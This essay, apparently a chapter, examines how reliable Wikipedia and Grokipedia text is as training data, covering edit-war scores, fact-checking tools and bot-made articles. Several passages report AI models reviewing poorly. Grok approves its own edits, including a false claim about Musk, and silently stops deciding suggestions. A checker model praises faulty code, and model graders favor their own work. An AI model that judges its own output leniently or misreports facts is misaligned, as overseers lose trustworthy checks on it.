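An obvious remedy is to train only on text that has stayed on the page for a while. With a dump that includes full page histories, a program can trace each sentence to the edit that added it. The date of a page's last change isn't enough, because a page edited yesterday may consist mostly of sentences from ten years ago.

In the example above, dropping everything less than a week old would remove the four short-lived errors and 35 of the long-lived ones, only about 2% of the errors in the snapshot. The filter improves new text much more. If people add 1,000 statements a day and 100 of them are wrong, a tenth of the newest text is wrong. An hour later, editors have removed 95 of the errors, and only 5 of the remaining 905 statements are wrong, or about 1 in 180. Waiting therefore makes new text about as accurate as old text, but doesn't improve the old text. It would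 also thwart anyone who inserted a falsehood just before a dump, though it would leave out the latest news.

A statement's survival on an unread page is almost no evidence that it is true, so it seems better to count readers as well as days. Half of the genuine articles that Kumar and colleagues used for comparison had fewer than about four views a day. But even a widely read article can be false. They found 375 hoaxes with more than 1,000 views each and 24 with more than 10,000. Hoaxes with more daily traffic tended to be caught sooner, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

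Surviving other people's edits is probably a better sign of accuracy than age or views. Someone who rewrites a paragraph has to read it and can fix it, as the editor who caught the Hume fib did. Adler and de Alfaro used this idea to build a system that raises authors' reputations when later editors keep their text and lowers them when editors undo it. Kumar and colleagues summarize the finding that edits by authors with a low reputation are more likely to be poor. A related tool, WikiTrust, colored text on a scale from orange (least trusted) to white (most trusted). A developer could use such scores to choose or weight training text sentence by sentence. But the scores measure what editors accept, which can be false. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, passed review as a Good Article and kept that rating for half a decade, so it would have passed almost any filter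 based on age or review.

Age can even make a sentence less reliable. A population figure or a medical claim may have been right when it was written but wrong by the time of the snapshot, and a filter that selects for old text will tend to let it through.

All these signals depend on people being able to change the text. Magnus, in *It took me years to write it* (2023), recalls computer scientist Jim Hendler's observation that Wikipedia earned acceptance partly by changing its culture and practices, which a program like ChatGPT doesn't have in the same way. Grok makes the final decision on corrections to Grokipedia, so a sentence may have survived there for a year because thousands of readers found it convincing or because Grok rejected every objection.

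## Edit wars, talk pages and public edit logs

When a sentence survives in a reference work, that is better evidence that it is right if people who doubted it could object and get an answer. Wikipedia keeps a record of most objections, with reverts in the page history and arguments on the talk page. Researchers have used these records to find out how often editors fight over an article, how the fights end and whether the article is better afterwards. Grokipedia also logs objections, and two groups of researchers examined its log in 2026.

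### Turning reverts into a score

A simple count of reverts is a poor measure of controversy, because editors also revert to remove vandalism. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, used a score that gives vandalism little weight. (Taha Yasseri later worked on one of the comparisons of Grokipedia with Wikipedia.) They calculated it from the full page histories of the English Wikipedia up to January 2010, in these steps:

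1. A program computes a short fingerprint of every version of an article. If version 12 has the same fingerprint as version 10, whoever saved version 12 reverted whoever saved version 11.
2. The program keeps only the pairs of editors who have each reverted the other. This removes many of the reverts in peaceful articles and few of those in disputed ones.
3. Each pair scores the number of edits that the less active of the two has made to the article. Vandals usually get blocked before they have made many edits, so fights with them score low.
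4. The program leaves out the highest score, so that a feud between two people doesn't make an article count as controversial.
5. It adds up the remaining scores and multiplies the total by the number of editors involved in mutual reverts.

As a formula, the controversy score *M* is

M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

where E is the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts, and Nᵈ and Nʳ are the numbers of edits that the reverted and the reverting editor have made to the article.

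Suppose that Ann has made 40 edits to the article about the concrete bridge, Ben 30, Carl 20 and Dee 3, and that Ann has exchanged reverts with each of the others. The three pairs score 30, 20 and 3. The sum without the highest score is 23, and multiplying it by the number of editors, four, gives *M* = 92. Yasseri and colleagues had people judge samples of articles and, based on those judgments, called an article controversial if it scored above about 1,000. If only two editors had reverted each other's edits, the article would score zero, because the only pair's score would be left out.

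The score works in any language because the program doesn't analyze the text. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) cites an independent study that found the score to be among the most reliable ways to identify very controversial articles. Tags that mark articles as controversial are less reliable. Yasseri and colleagues found no such tags on heavily disputed articles such as those on Gdansk and euthanasia.

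### Most articles have never had an edit war

| Controversy score | English Wikipedia articles, January 2010 | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | about 84,000 | 2.6% |
| Above 1,000 | about 12,000 | 0.4% |
| Above 1 million | fewer than 100 | 0.003% |

Yasseri and colleagues assumed that very short articles and those with fewer than 100 edits were free of conflict, so the true shares could be slightly higher. The score also ignores disputes between two people. But *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (2011), an earlier paper on the method, argues that it is more likely to overestimate conflict than to underestimate it.

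An article can be heavily edited without being fought over. The articles on Benjamin Franklin and pumpkins had about as many edits as some of the most disputed ones, but developed peacefully. Any direct effect of public argument on accuracy is limited to a small minority of articles, mostly on subjects such as religion and politics. The rest depend on ordinary editing and on somebody noticing mistakes.

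Yasseri and colleagues then followed the controversial articles from edit to edit and found three patterns.

- **Consensus.** The score climbs faster and faster, slows down and then hardly moves. The editors have settled on a text, and new edits no longer set off reverts.
- **Repeated wars.** The article settles, and then a fight breaks out again. In 44 articles on well-established concepts and facts, where outside events should matter little, the wars came about 1,300 edits apart. One likely cause is the steady arrival of new editors who dislike the settled version.
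- **Endless war.** The editors never agree, even temporarily.

Most controversial articles fit the first or the last pattern. Articles with higher scores were more often in endless wars, and practically all of those scoring above a million were.

The date of a snapshot hardly matters once the editors have reached a consensus, but in an endless edit war it determines which side's wording a model learns. A developer who downloads the full page histories could compute the score with little computing power and treat the worst articles differently. There are so few of these articles that people could read them all.

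### Politically mixed groups of editors

In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues asked whether articles are better when their editors disagree about politics. They studied about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science, using all edits up to December 2016. The paper appeared in a journal in 2019.

The researchers gave each editor a score from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. Editors who had added little to either scored near zero. The researchers used the variance of these scores among an article's editors to measure how politically mixed the group was. They graded each article's quality with a Wikimedia program that sorts articles into six grades, from stub to featured article.

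Articles by more mixed groups tended to have higher grades. After allowing for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience, the researchers found that one extra unit of variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for politics and by about 2 for both social issues and science.

The figure of 19 needs some context. On a scale from −1 to 1, one unit of variance is the difference between a group whose members all have the same score and a group split evenly between the two extremes. Real groups differ much less. Among all editors of political articles, the variance was only 0.04. If two groups differ by 0.1, which is still a lot, the odds change by a factor of

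- 19^0.1 ≈ 1.34 for politics
- 2^0.1 ≈ 1.07 for social issues and science.

So the association is moderate for politics and weak for the other two.

The link between having editors from both parties and article quality is a correlation. Editors chose which articles to work on, so a prominent subject may attract people from both parties as well as better sources and more careful writers. Controlling for length and number of edits removes only part of this problem. A good article may also attract a wider range of editors. An experiment could test whether mixing editors improves quality by choosing articles at random and inviting editors from the missing party to work on them.

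The measurements are rough as well. When the researchers surveyed editors, the editors' political scores correlated only weakly with the party they said they supported (0.35, among 28 Americans). An editor who fills conservative articles with criticism would count as a conservative. The quality program grades an article's content without checking whether its statements are true, so a well-organized article with many footnotes can get a high grade and still be wrong. Even human reviewers passed one such article, about the invented Bicholim war.

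The talk pages offer some evidence of how disagreement could help. Shi and colleagues compared the most mixed third of the groups with the least mixed third. The mixed groups discussed a slightly narrower range of subjects (by 5.6%) in more varied language (by 23.4%). Their debates tended to be longer but less abusive, and they cited Wikipedia's policies more often. This makes sense, since editors who don't share opinions have to appeal to shared rules, many of which are about sources. Greenstein and Zhu's finding that much-revised articles were closer to Britannica in slant fits this explanation. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also fits it, because it treats the political differences among the Serbian edition's editors as one of that edition's strengths.

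### When persistence or numbers win

The main argument against relying on this process is that the better-supported side doesn't necessarily win. After reading many talk pages, Yasseri and colleagues wrote that "debates rarely conclude on the basis of merit". Most ended because outsiders intervened, everyone was exhausted or one group clearly outnumbered the other. A few people who hardly ever changed their minds did most of the arguing, and editors who joined later had little chance of becoming central to the debate. In many articles, the five pairs of editors who fought most accounted for more than half of the controversy score.

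Talk pages didn't calm edit wars either. On the English Wikipedia, articles with longer talk pages tended to have higher controversy scores (a correlation of 0.54). Hungarian editors mostly skipped the discussion and reverted each other in the article.

The remark about merit is an impression from reading and isn't based on a count. It also concerns only the small share of articles with serious conflicts. A debate that ends in exhaustion can still end correctly if the people with poor sources give up first, but no one seems to have measured how often that happens. Researchers could measure it by giving experts the winning and losing versions of disputed sentences, unlabeled, and asking which is better supported.

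Requests for comment, which are meant to bring in outsiders, often fail. *rfc.sql* (Im, 2018) is a dataset of 7,316 of these requests from the English Wikipedia, dating from 2011 to 2017. MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* describes what Im and colleagues found in it. About 57% of the requests ended with a formal closing summary, and roughly another 10% ended informally because nearly everyone agreed. The remaining third went stale, meaning a bot removed the notice after 30 days with nothing settled.

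The researchers also interviewed ten of the editors who close the most requests. Some requests failed because the person who opened them described the issue unclearly or in a biased way. Others grew so long from bickering that no volunteer wanted to read and summarize them. Some topics were too obscure to interest outsiders. Too few people were willing to close difficult discussions, much as Nupedia had too few reviewers. After a week of discussion, a program could predict with 75% accuracy whether a request would go stale.

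When a request goes stale, the decision stays with the editors who couldn't agree. This presumably favors whoever is more willing to keep reverting, although the limit on reverts restrains both sides. Wikipedia also offers mediation by a volunteer, but according to *I Beg to Differ* (2021), the editors must first show that they have recently discussed the matter at length. That rule is a sensible way to limit the volunteers' workload, but it also gives an advantage to people with time to argue.

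### Grok as author, critic and judge

Only registered users can suggest changes to Grokipedia, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. PolitiFact reported that readers at first could not see which changes had been made. Grokipedia later added a log of suggestions and decisions to each article and a public, site-wide feed of edits.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University copied that feed and analyzed the edits from October 2025 to January 2026. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December and grew to more than three-quarters of the total. Many of Grok's suggestions seemed to come from the day's news or trending topics on X. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

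Grok does reject some of its own suggestions. It proposed adding to the article on the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the addition as too minor. Many Wikipedia editors would have done the same. But the acceptance rate doesn't show whether Grok was right to reject that third of its suggestions and accept the rest. On 31 January, a day after the release of a large batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned Musk, when they had mentioned him several times. If the same model proposes and reviews a claim, whatever caused an error in the proposal may also cause the model to miss it in review.

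People could sometimes get Grok to correct serious errors. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), the journalist Charlie Savage describes an entry that had accurate biographical details but also included criticism based on articles that didn't exist and events that never happened. With help from a reader who proposed an experiment, Savage got Grok to remove most of the inventions. On Wikipedia, he could have raised the problem on the talk page, where other people could have checked the claims, but on Grokipedia the corrections depended only on the model that had made the claims up.

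### The log that stopped

DiResta and Robertson reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (August 2026) that even this procedure had stopped working. They had noticed suggestions that had waited more than six weeks, whereas the median decision in the Tow Center's data took about three minutes. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, and tested this by suggesting that the article on SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, mention its stock market launch. Other users had already suggested the same thing, some the day after the launch on 12 June, and were still waiting.

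The researchers then looked for the same problem across the site. Grokipedia has no public ranking of its articles, so they typed the 10,000 most common words in its titles into the search box and collected the popular pages it suggested, more than 300,000 in all. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggestions.

None of the articles had a decision dated later than the last week of April. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day users sent them, and had decided nothing since. Articles on major politicians and a second-division football club showed the same pattern, which rules out a ban on particular topics. A flood of spam doesn't explain the stop either, because about 97% of the suggestions were labelled as factual updates, and Grokipedia had approved or carried out 76.5% of those before the decisions stopped.

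In the sample, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. People were still submitting about 216 a week, or only about 3,000 between late April and early August, so most of the backlog probably dates from before the stop. Grok had apparently been leaving a few percent of suggestions undecided even while the system worked.

Grok wrote 57.8% of all the suggestions in the sample, less than the Tow Center's three-quarters, partly because Grok's suggestions had tailed off between March and mid-April, before the decisions stopped. As on Wikipedia's disputed pages, a small group did much of the human work. Just 13 people sent in nearly 40,000 suggestions, 42.6% of the human total, and they had no way to find out what had happened to the system.

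The articles might still have changed without being logged. DiResta and Robertson checked this using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They found about 480 Grokipedia pages archived both before and after 24 April, and the main text had not changed on any of them. If those pages were typical, the share of articles that had changed was almost certainly below about 0.6%. They probably weren't typical, because the archive tends to save popular pages more often, but those are also the pages that most need updates.

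For five months, then, a sentence's survival on Grokipedia was no evidence that it was reliable, but a filter that favors long-lasting text would still have counted those months in the sentence's favor.

The researchers also found that old decisions had changed. Each suggestion is attached to a highlighted passage, and many of these passages disappeared on 14 March, when Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its articles on a large scale. The log then began to show accepted suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found." In the Tow Center's copy, for example, Grok had approved ten edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include the requested changes. This looks like a software fault rather than a cover-up, but anyone who used the log to learn which corrections were sound would get those nine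 wrong.

xAI gave no explanation, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* notes that it did not respond to questions from The Verge, a technology site.

Updates resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was rechecking some articles and handling users' suggestions again. The blogger Camestros Felapton (2026), in *Slopopedia lurches back*, found that Grokipedia now recorded the deaths of people who had died since April, but that less prominent pages still had many errors. By early November, according to Adair, the site was showing readers' requests and whether Grok had approved them. Nobody seems to have reported whether Grok worked through the backlog or whether xAI corrected the mislabeled decisions.

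### The two procedures side by side

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Almost anyone, by editing the article or writing on its talk page | Registered users, through a form |
| Who decides | Other editors, sometimes with an uninvolved editor to sum up | Grok |
| Where the reasons are | Edit summaries, talk pages and closing statements | A log on each article, with Grok's reasons in at least some cases |
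| Whether the record can change | New edits leave old versions in place, though administrators can hide some | Past decisions changed after the March rewrite |

Few corrections on Wikipedia need a month-long request for comment, so it is a poor benchmark for the speed of Grok's three-minute decisions. Somebody who wants to record a death or a stock market launch can usually just edit the article.

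Both procedures can also stall. If a Wikipedia request for comment goes stale, editors can still change the article, look for better sources or start a new discussion, but Grokipedia's users had no other way to correct anything when Grok stopped approving or rejecting suggested edits.

The reasons for Wikipedia edits are easier to find than to use, because an edit summary may be empty or misleading and a talk page can run to hundreds of thousands of words. Grok's short explanations are easier to read, but someone who suggests an edit can't ask another reviewer to look at the suggestion.

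Wikipedia administrators can hide old versions of an article for reasons such as libel or private information, and deleting an article removes its history from public view. These actions normally leave an entry in a public log. Wikimedia also publishes the full histories for anyone to download, so people with earlier copies could detect a secret change to an old version by comparing the two. DiResta and Robertson could find the relabeled decisions on Grokipedia only because the Tow Center had saved the public feed, which stopped working by early March.

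## Tests of automated fact-checkers

Nobody objects to most of the sentences in Wikipedia or Grokipedia, and there are too many to check by hand. Wiki Education's staff needed a month to check 178 articles, so a developer who wants to check millions of machine-written articles before training on them will have to use programs for most of the work. Judging a program requires knowing both how often it passes false claims and how often it rejects true ones, because a program that rejects everything never passes a false claim.

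### Claim by claim

Most automated fact-checkers split a text into single claims, search for evidence on each one, and have a language model judge whether the evidence supports it. For example, the sentence "Designed by a local engineer, the bridge opened in 1904 and was the first concrete bridge in the country" contains three claims. If the evidence supports the first two but not the third, the sentence scores two-thirds.

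*FActScore* (2023) made this approach popular, and its score for a text is simply

score = claims the source supports ÷ all claims in the text

The original tests used biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE, a program from the following year, used Google searches instead of a fixed source and GPT-3.5 as the language model.

The score is easy to understand, but it ignores what a text leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. It also counts every claim equally, so a wrong birth order lowers it as much as a misdescribed theory. And it can miss errors that arise only when claims are combined. Grokipedia merged two men called Bill Adair into one biography, and many of the claims in it were true of one man or the other.

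*OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that the method also assumes its source never contradicts itself. A later test found that Wikipedia contradicts itself fairly often.

### SIDE and Wikipedia's weakest citations

*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes SIDE, a program that looks for citations that don't support their sentences and suggests better ones. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. SIDE turns a sentence and its context into search queries, runs them on a collection of 134 million web pages, and scores the passages it finds by how well they seem to support the sentence. It scores the existing citation the same way, and suggests a new page if one scores higher.

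The researchers trained the scoring model on Wikipedia, rewarding it for ranking the page an editor had cited above other pages from the search. Some of those citations were bad, but enough were good for the model to learn from them. For nearly half of the test citations, SIDE's top choice was the page Wikipedia cited.

The researchers tested whether SIDE could find bad citations by mixing citations that editors had tagged "failed verification" with citations from featured articles, which have Wikipedia's highest rating. At a strict setting, about 90% of the citations SIDE picked out were tagged, but it found only 15% of all the tagged citations. A much cruder rule, based only on how specific the web address was, also worked surprisingly well, because many failed citations link to a newspaper's home page or another general page. Some of the failures SIDE caught were therefore probably easy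 to find.

Paid annotators then compared SIDE's suggestions with the existing citations. For the 10% of citations that SIDE considered weakest, they preferred its suggestion 70% of the time. But they saw only one passage from each source, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The researchers looked again at 136 citations in which the annotators had found no evidence:

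- 41% really had none.
- 18% supported part of the claim.
- 30% supported all of it, in one passage or in several together.
- 10% had the evidence somewhere the program couldn't read, such as a video or behind a paywall.

So "no evidence" was the right verdict less than half the time.

Wikipedia users, who could open the full sources, were less enthusiastic about SIDE's citations than the paid annotators were. Scientific American's *A More Reliable Wikipedia Could Come from AI Research Assistants* reports that 21% preferred SIDE's citation, 10% preferred the existing one, and 39% wanted neither. SIDE was better at finding citations that needed attention than at replacing them. The researcher Aleksandra Urman pointed out that users who wanted neither citation would still have had to search for a source themselves.

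### Contradictions between articles

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a program that looks for errors in Wikipedia by taking a single fact and searching the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it. For example, one article gave 1515 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault, but a table elsewhere dated the title's creation 23 years earlier.

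CLAIRE checked 700 random facts from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44 as contradictions, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The true rate is probably higher, since CLAIRE must have missed some. In a larger collection of contradictions from Wikipedia's more important articles, over half involved numbers, and many of those were off by exactly one, often in a year.

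A contradiction usually means that at least one article is wrong or out of date, but someone has to find out which. A checker that uses Wikipedia as its source and stops at the first supporting passage will pass a claim that another article contradicts. Contradictions also affect the labels in test sets. In FEVEROUS, a widely used set of test claims, 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported conflicted with something else in Wikipedia.

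Nearly half of CLAIRE's flags on the random facts were false alarms. All the programs in the study often confused people or things with the same name. They also mistook rounding, translated titles and figures from different years for contradictions. Without human filtering, CLAIRE scored a contradicted fact higher than a consistent one 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That test used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current one may do much better. Despite these errors, eight experienced editors found 65% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than without it.

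### ChatGPT and the featured articles

Bayer (2025), in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, ran a much simpler test with a stronger model. Each day for a month from 5 October 2025, Bayer gave ChatGPT 5 that day's featured article and the prompt "Find at least one error in this Wikipedia page". Bayer, who has edited Wikipedia since 2003, then investigated all 56 alleged errors and confirmed 38 of them (68%). ChatGPT had found at least one valid error in 28 of the 31 articles.

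Some of the errors were trivial, such as a distance of 5 miles converted to 10 kilometers. Others were long-standing. The article on the New York skyscraper 70 Pine Street gave it 70 floors in one place and 67 in another, apparently because of vandalism in 2020 that nobody noticed for more than five years, even during the article's featured-article review or its day on the main page. Another article said that a Croatian peninsula had no roads until 1946, but its source said there were no roads for vehicles and mentioned older ones for pack animals.

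The false alarms had various causes. ChatGPT rejected a news story about the video game *The Witcher 3* as a source for a sales figure for another game, *Terraria*, although the story mentioned the figure in passing. ChatGPT measured an archaeological site's distance from the sea to the wrong point on the coast. It also flagged missing text and stray punctuation that readers of the page would never have seen, probably because it had received a garbled copy.

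One disagreement that was harder to settle concerned Wikipedia's statement that *People* magazine had ranked Chris Pratt second among 2014's sexiest men. The cited news article supported this, but according to ChatGPT, *People* publishes no such ranking. Bayer thought ChatGPT was probably right. A program that only compared the statement with its citation would have accepted it.

ChatGPT averaged less than one unconfirmed complaint per article, which is little work for an editor who checks each one. A program that automatically acted on every complaint would have made a change without good reason about a third of the time. The trial also didn't measure how many errors ChatGPT missed, since the prompt asked for only one and nobody searched the articles for the rest.

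### Is the reference real?

The published scores for programs that check whether a cited work exists range from worse than a coin toss to nearly perfect.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the worst results in *GHOSTCITE*. They gave 13 models 100 references from computer science papers, half of them valid, and asked whether each was valid. The models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, were right 38% of the time on average. GPT-5 scored 36%. The best, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56%, but only because it rejected nearly every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

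A score of 38% is odd, since random guessing should give about 50%. The valid references may have been unusually hard to find, because most of the ones the researchers checked by hand were those their own software had failed to match. The researchers also turned on web search through an outside service, and they warn that this may not have activated the companies' full search tools. The result is good evidence against asking a 2025 model for a quick verdict, but it doesn't show much about what a model with working search can do.

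*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly newer models on a much larger collection. GPT-5.2 was right 96.5% of the time on a mix of clean genuine references and ones the researchers had altered or invented, and it never rejected a genuine one. On much messier references from real manuscripts and scholarly websites, its accuracy fell to 55.9% and it rejected 48% of the genuine ones. The researchers also found that chatbots did not reliably search even when told to.

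Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because genuine references made up 86% of the real-world set. A program that accepted every reference would have been 86% accurate, which is higher than any existing model or tool in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro at 84.3%. Only the researchers' own program did better, at 94.9%. It extracts the title, authors and other details, searches the web, and consults scholarly databases if the answer is still unclear.

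*HALLMARK* (2026) is probably the most useful of these tests. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger collected references with 14 kinds of error and gave both error rates for every checker. They repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in September 2026. The table compares some results from the three tests, which used different references, so only rows from the same test are directly comparable.

| Test | Checker | Bad references caught | Good references rejected |
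|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models, average | 46% | 70% |
| Shi and colleagues, real-world set | GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| | the researchers' program | 95% | 5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% |
| | GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| | rules, then Sonnet 4.6 with searches | 99% | 4% |

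Sonnet 4.6 rejects 16% of good references, and because bad references are rare, most of the ones it rejects are good. If 20 of 1,000 references are bad, it catches about 18 of them and wrongly flags about 158 good ones, so only about one flag in ten is correct.

Giving a model access to databases can make this worse. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 13% of good references when it worked from memory in a May run and 43% when it had a search tool, because it tended to reject a reference as soon as one database didn't have it, even though no database is complete. The system in the last row of the table avoids this by letting a rule-based program settle the clear cases and passing only the uncertain ones to the model. But Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the test, and they treat its score as an upper bound.

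*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) also reports that a program caught 97.1% of known fabricated references in real submissions, but that figure doesn't measure how often the program wrongly flagged genuine ones.

If a developer discards everything a checker flags, false alarms can remove a disproportionate share of the newest knowledge, which is much of the reason for training on new text. GPT-5.1 rejected 41% of good references in the main set and 76% of good references to papers from 2024 and 2025. The two Claude models did about as well on recent papers as on older ones. However, Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on the main set doubled between May and September under the same model name, so anyone who relies on a hosted model as a checker has to keep testing it.

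None of these programs checks whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it. Only 7% of the articles in Wiki Education's audit cited invented sources, so a program that caught every invented source would still have missed most of the problem.

### What a second checker adds

One way to catch more errors is to use two checkers and keep only the claims that both pass. How much this helps depends on how often the checkers make the same mistakes.

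Suppose that 90% of the claims in a set of drafts are true, and that a checker passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After one check, the share of false claims is

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

Now add a second checker that is exactly as good. The table starts with 1,000 claims.

| Checking | True claims kept | False claims kept | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
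| One checker | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Two that err independently | 812 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Two that partly share errors | 812 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Two that err on the same claims | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |

(In the "partly share" row, the new checker passes 60% of the false claims that got past the other one.)

The checkers have the same individual scores in every row, so testing them separately would not show whether the second is worth adding.

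Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to agree on wrong answers even when different companies had built them. Picking the same wrong option isn't quite the same as approving a false sentence, so the 60% figure can't be used directly in the calculation above. But it suggests that the bottom two rows of the table are more realistic than full independence.

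It is just as bad for a checker to share the writer's errors. The 20% in the example is an average over false claims in general, but a draft contains the ones its writer found plausible. If the checker finds them plausible too, it might pass 60% of them, and 6.6% of the claims left after one check would be false.

Gozel found an extreme case of this in programming. One model wrote many solutions to a small task, merging ranges of numbers that overlap or touch, and Claude Opus 4.8 helped to score them. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions were wrong but got high scores. A typical one merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. Opus 4.8 found the faulty line, described what it did, and praised it. It solved the task itself only once in three tries, and its failed attempts contained versions of the same mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, solved the task every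 time and accepted only 4 wrong solutions. A developer choosing a checker should therefore test it on the actual job, since a larger or more expensive model may not check better.

On that task, the problem disappeared when the checker had to write its own answer before seeing the candidate's. On another task, the checker's own answer was wrong, and the same precaution led it to accept more wrong solutions. The experiment was small and involved code, but fact-checking probably has the same limitation, because a checker that compares a sentence only with its own answer can't correct errors in that answer. Comparing the sentence with a retrieved source should help, if the checker reads the source carefully.

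Models also tend to favor their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries higher than human judges thought they deserved, and that training a model to recognize its own writing made the bias stronger. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that graders also favored other models whose mistakes resembled their own. Scoring a summary is partly a matter of taste, though, and there is less room for taste in checking whether a passage gives the date 1904. Still, Grok is about the least independent reviewer possible for Grok's own articles.

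A developer can measure how much a second checker adds by having people check a random sample of the claims that both checkers passed. This doesn't require knowing why the two agree. In the example above, a sample of 300 would contain about seven false claims if the second checker added nothing, and one or two if it were independent of the first.

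## Small Wikipedias, bot-made articles and text that spread

Sampling a checker's output works only if someone can read the text and judge it. Programs that turn databases into articles, and more recently machine translation, have added articles to some Wikipedias much faster than those editions have gained people who can do this. The extreme case is the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. It has 6.1 million articles, more than any other edition except English, and about 210 active users, or roughly 29,000 articles per active user. The English Wikipedia has 29.

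### Articles filled in from databases

In October 2002 an American editor, Derek Ramsey, ran a program called Rambot that added more than 30,000 articles on American towns and counties to the English Wikipedia. Rambot put figures from the 2000 census into ready-made sentences about population, households and income.

Sverker Johansson, a Swedish linguist and physicist, later did the same on a far larger scale. His program, Lsjbot, wrote articles about species and places in Swedish and two Philippine languages, Cebuano and Waray. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that bots created 99% of the articles in the Cebuano Wikipedia, 90% in the Waray and 68% in the Swedish.

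A template is a sentence with blanks, such as "[Town] is in [county] and had [number] residents in 2000." If the table is correct and the program fills each blank from the right column, every article is correct, and a speaker of the language has to check the grammar only once. A program that confuses households with residents gets all 30,000 towns wrong, but anyone who knows one of the towns can spot the mistake, and rerunning the corrected program fixes every article. A wrong row in the table affects only one article, and a program can often find it by comparing the table with another one.

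When a language model drafts articles freely, its errors are scattered. Suppose it writes 30,000 town articles with ten statements each, and 1% of the statements are wrong. The articles then contain 3,000 errors with nothing obvious in common, so correcting one doesn't fix the others. Someone who checked 100 statements would expect to find one error.

But articles made from templates repeat any errors in the tables they draw on. Lsjbot took many places from GeoNames, a free database with duplicate and misplaced entries, and made articles from those entries too. Swedish editors have since deleted more than a million articles. Figures from one census also go out of date all at once, and someone has to run the program again.

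The Volapük edition provoked the biggest argument about such articles. Volapük is a 19th-century constructed language with perhaps 200 speakers. In 2007 Sérgio Meira used a program to make articles from pre-translated templates, mostly about cities in France, Italy and the United States. The edition grew from about 5,000 articles in June to over 110,000 in November. Chuck Smith, the founder of the Esperanto Wikipedia, objected to "quantity at the great expense of quality". Meira answered that rapid growth was a slightly crazy way to interest people in the language.

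Other editors proposed closing the edition, then proposed removing all the bot-made articles. Both proposals had failed by the end of January 2008. Editors deleted most of the articles around 2022, so snapshots could include them for about fifteen years.

### Editions with few competent speakers

A bot that fills in a correct Volapük sentence at least produces correct Volapük, but a human editor can get the language itself wrong. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that much of the Scots Wikipedia was not really in Scots. An American teenager who didn't speak the language had written at least 20,000 of its articles, about a third of the total, largely by respelling English and swapping in words from a dictionary. The teenager had started at 12 and apparently meant well. The edition had page histories, talk pages and a revert button throughout, but too few Scots speakers were reading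 it to use them.

The Greenlandic edition was worse off. Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the edition on 12 September 2025, and *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces its reasons. Most articles were short or unintelligible. People had pasted in text from experimental translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate, and much of it was nonsense. The only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete it. The committee feared that the edition would misrepresent the language, and ordered the remaining content moved to a site for trial editions.

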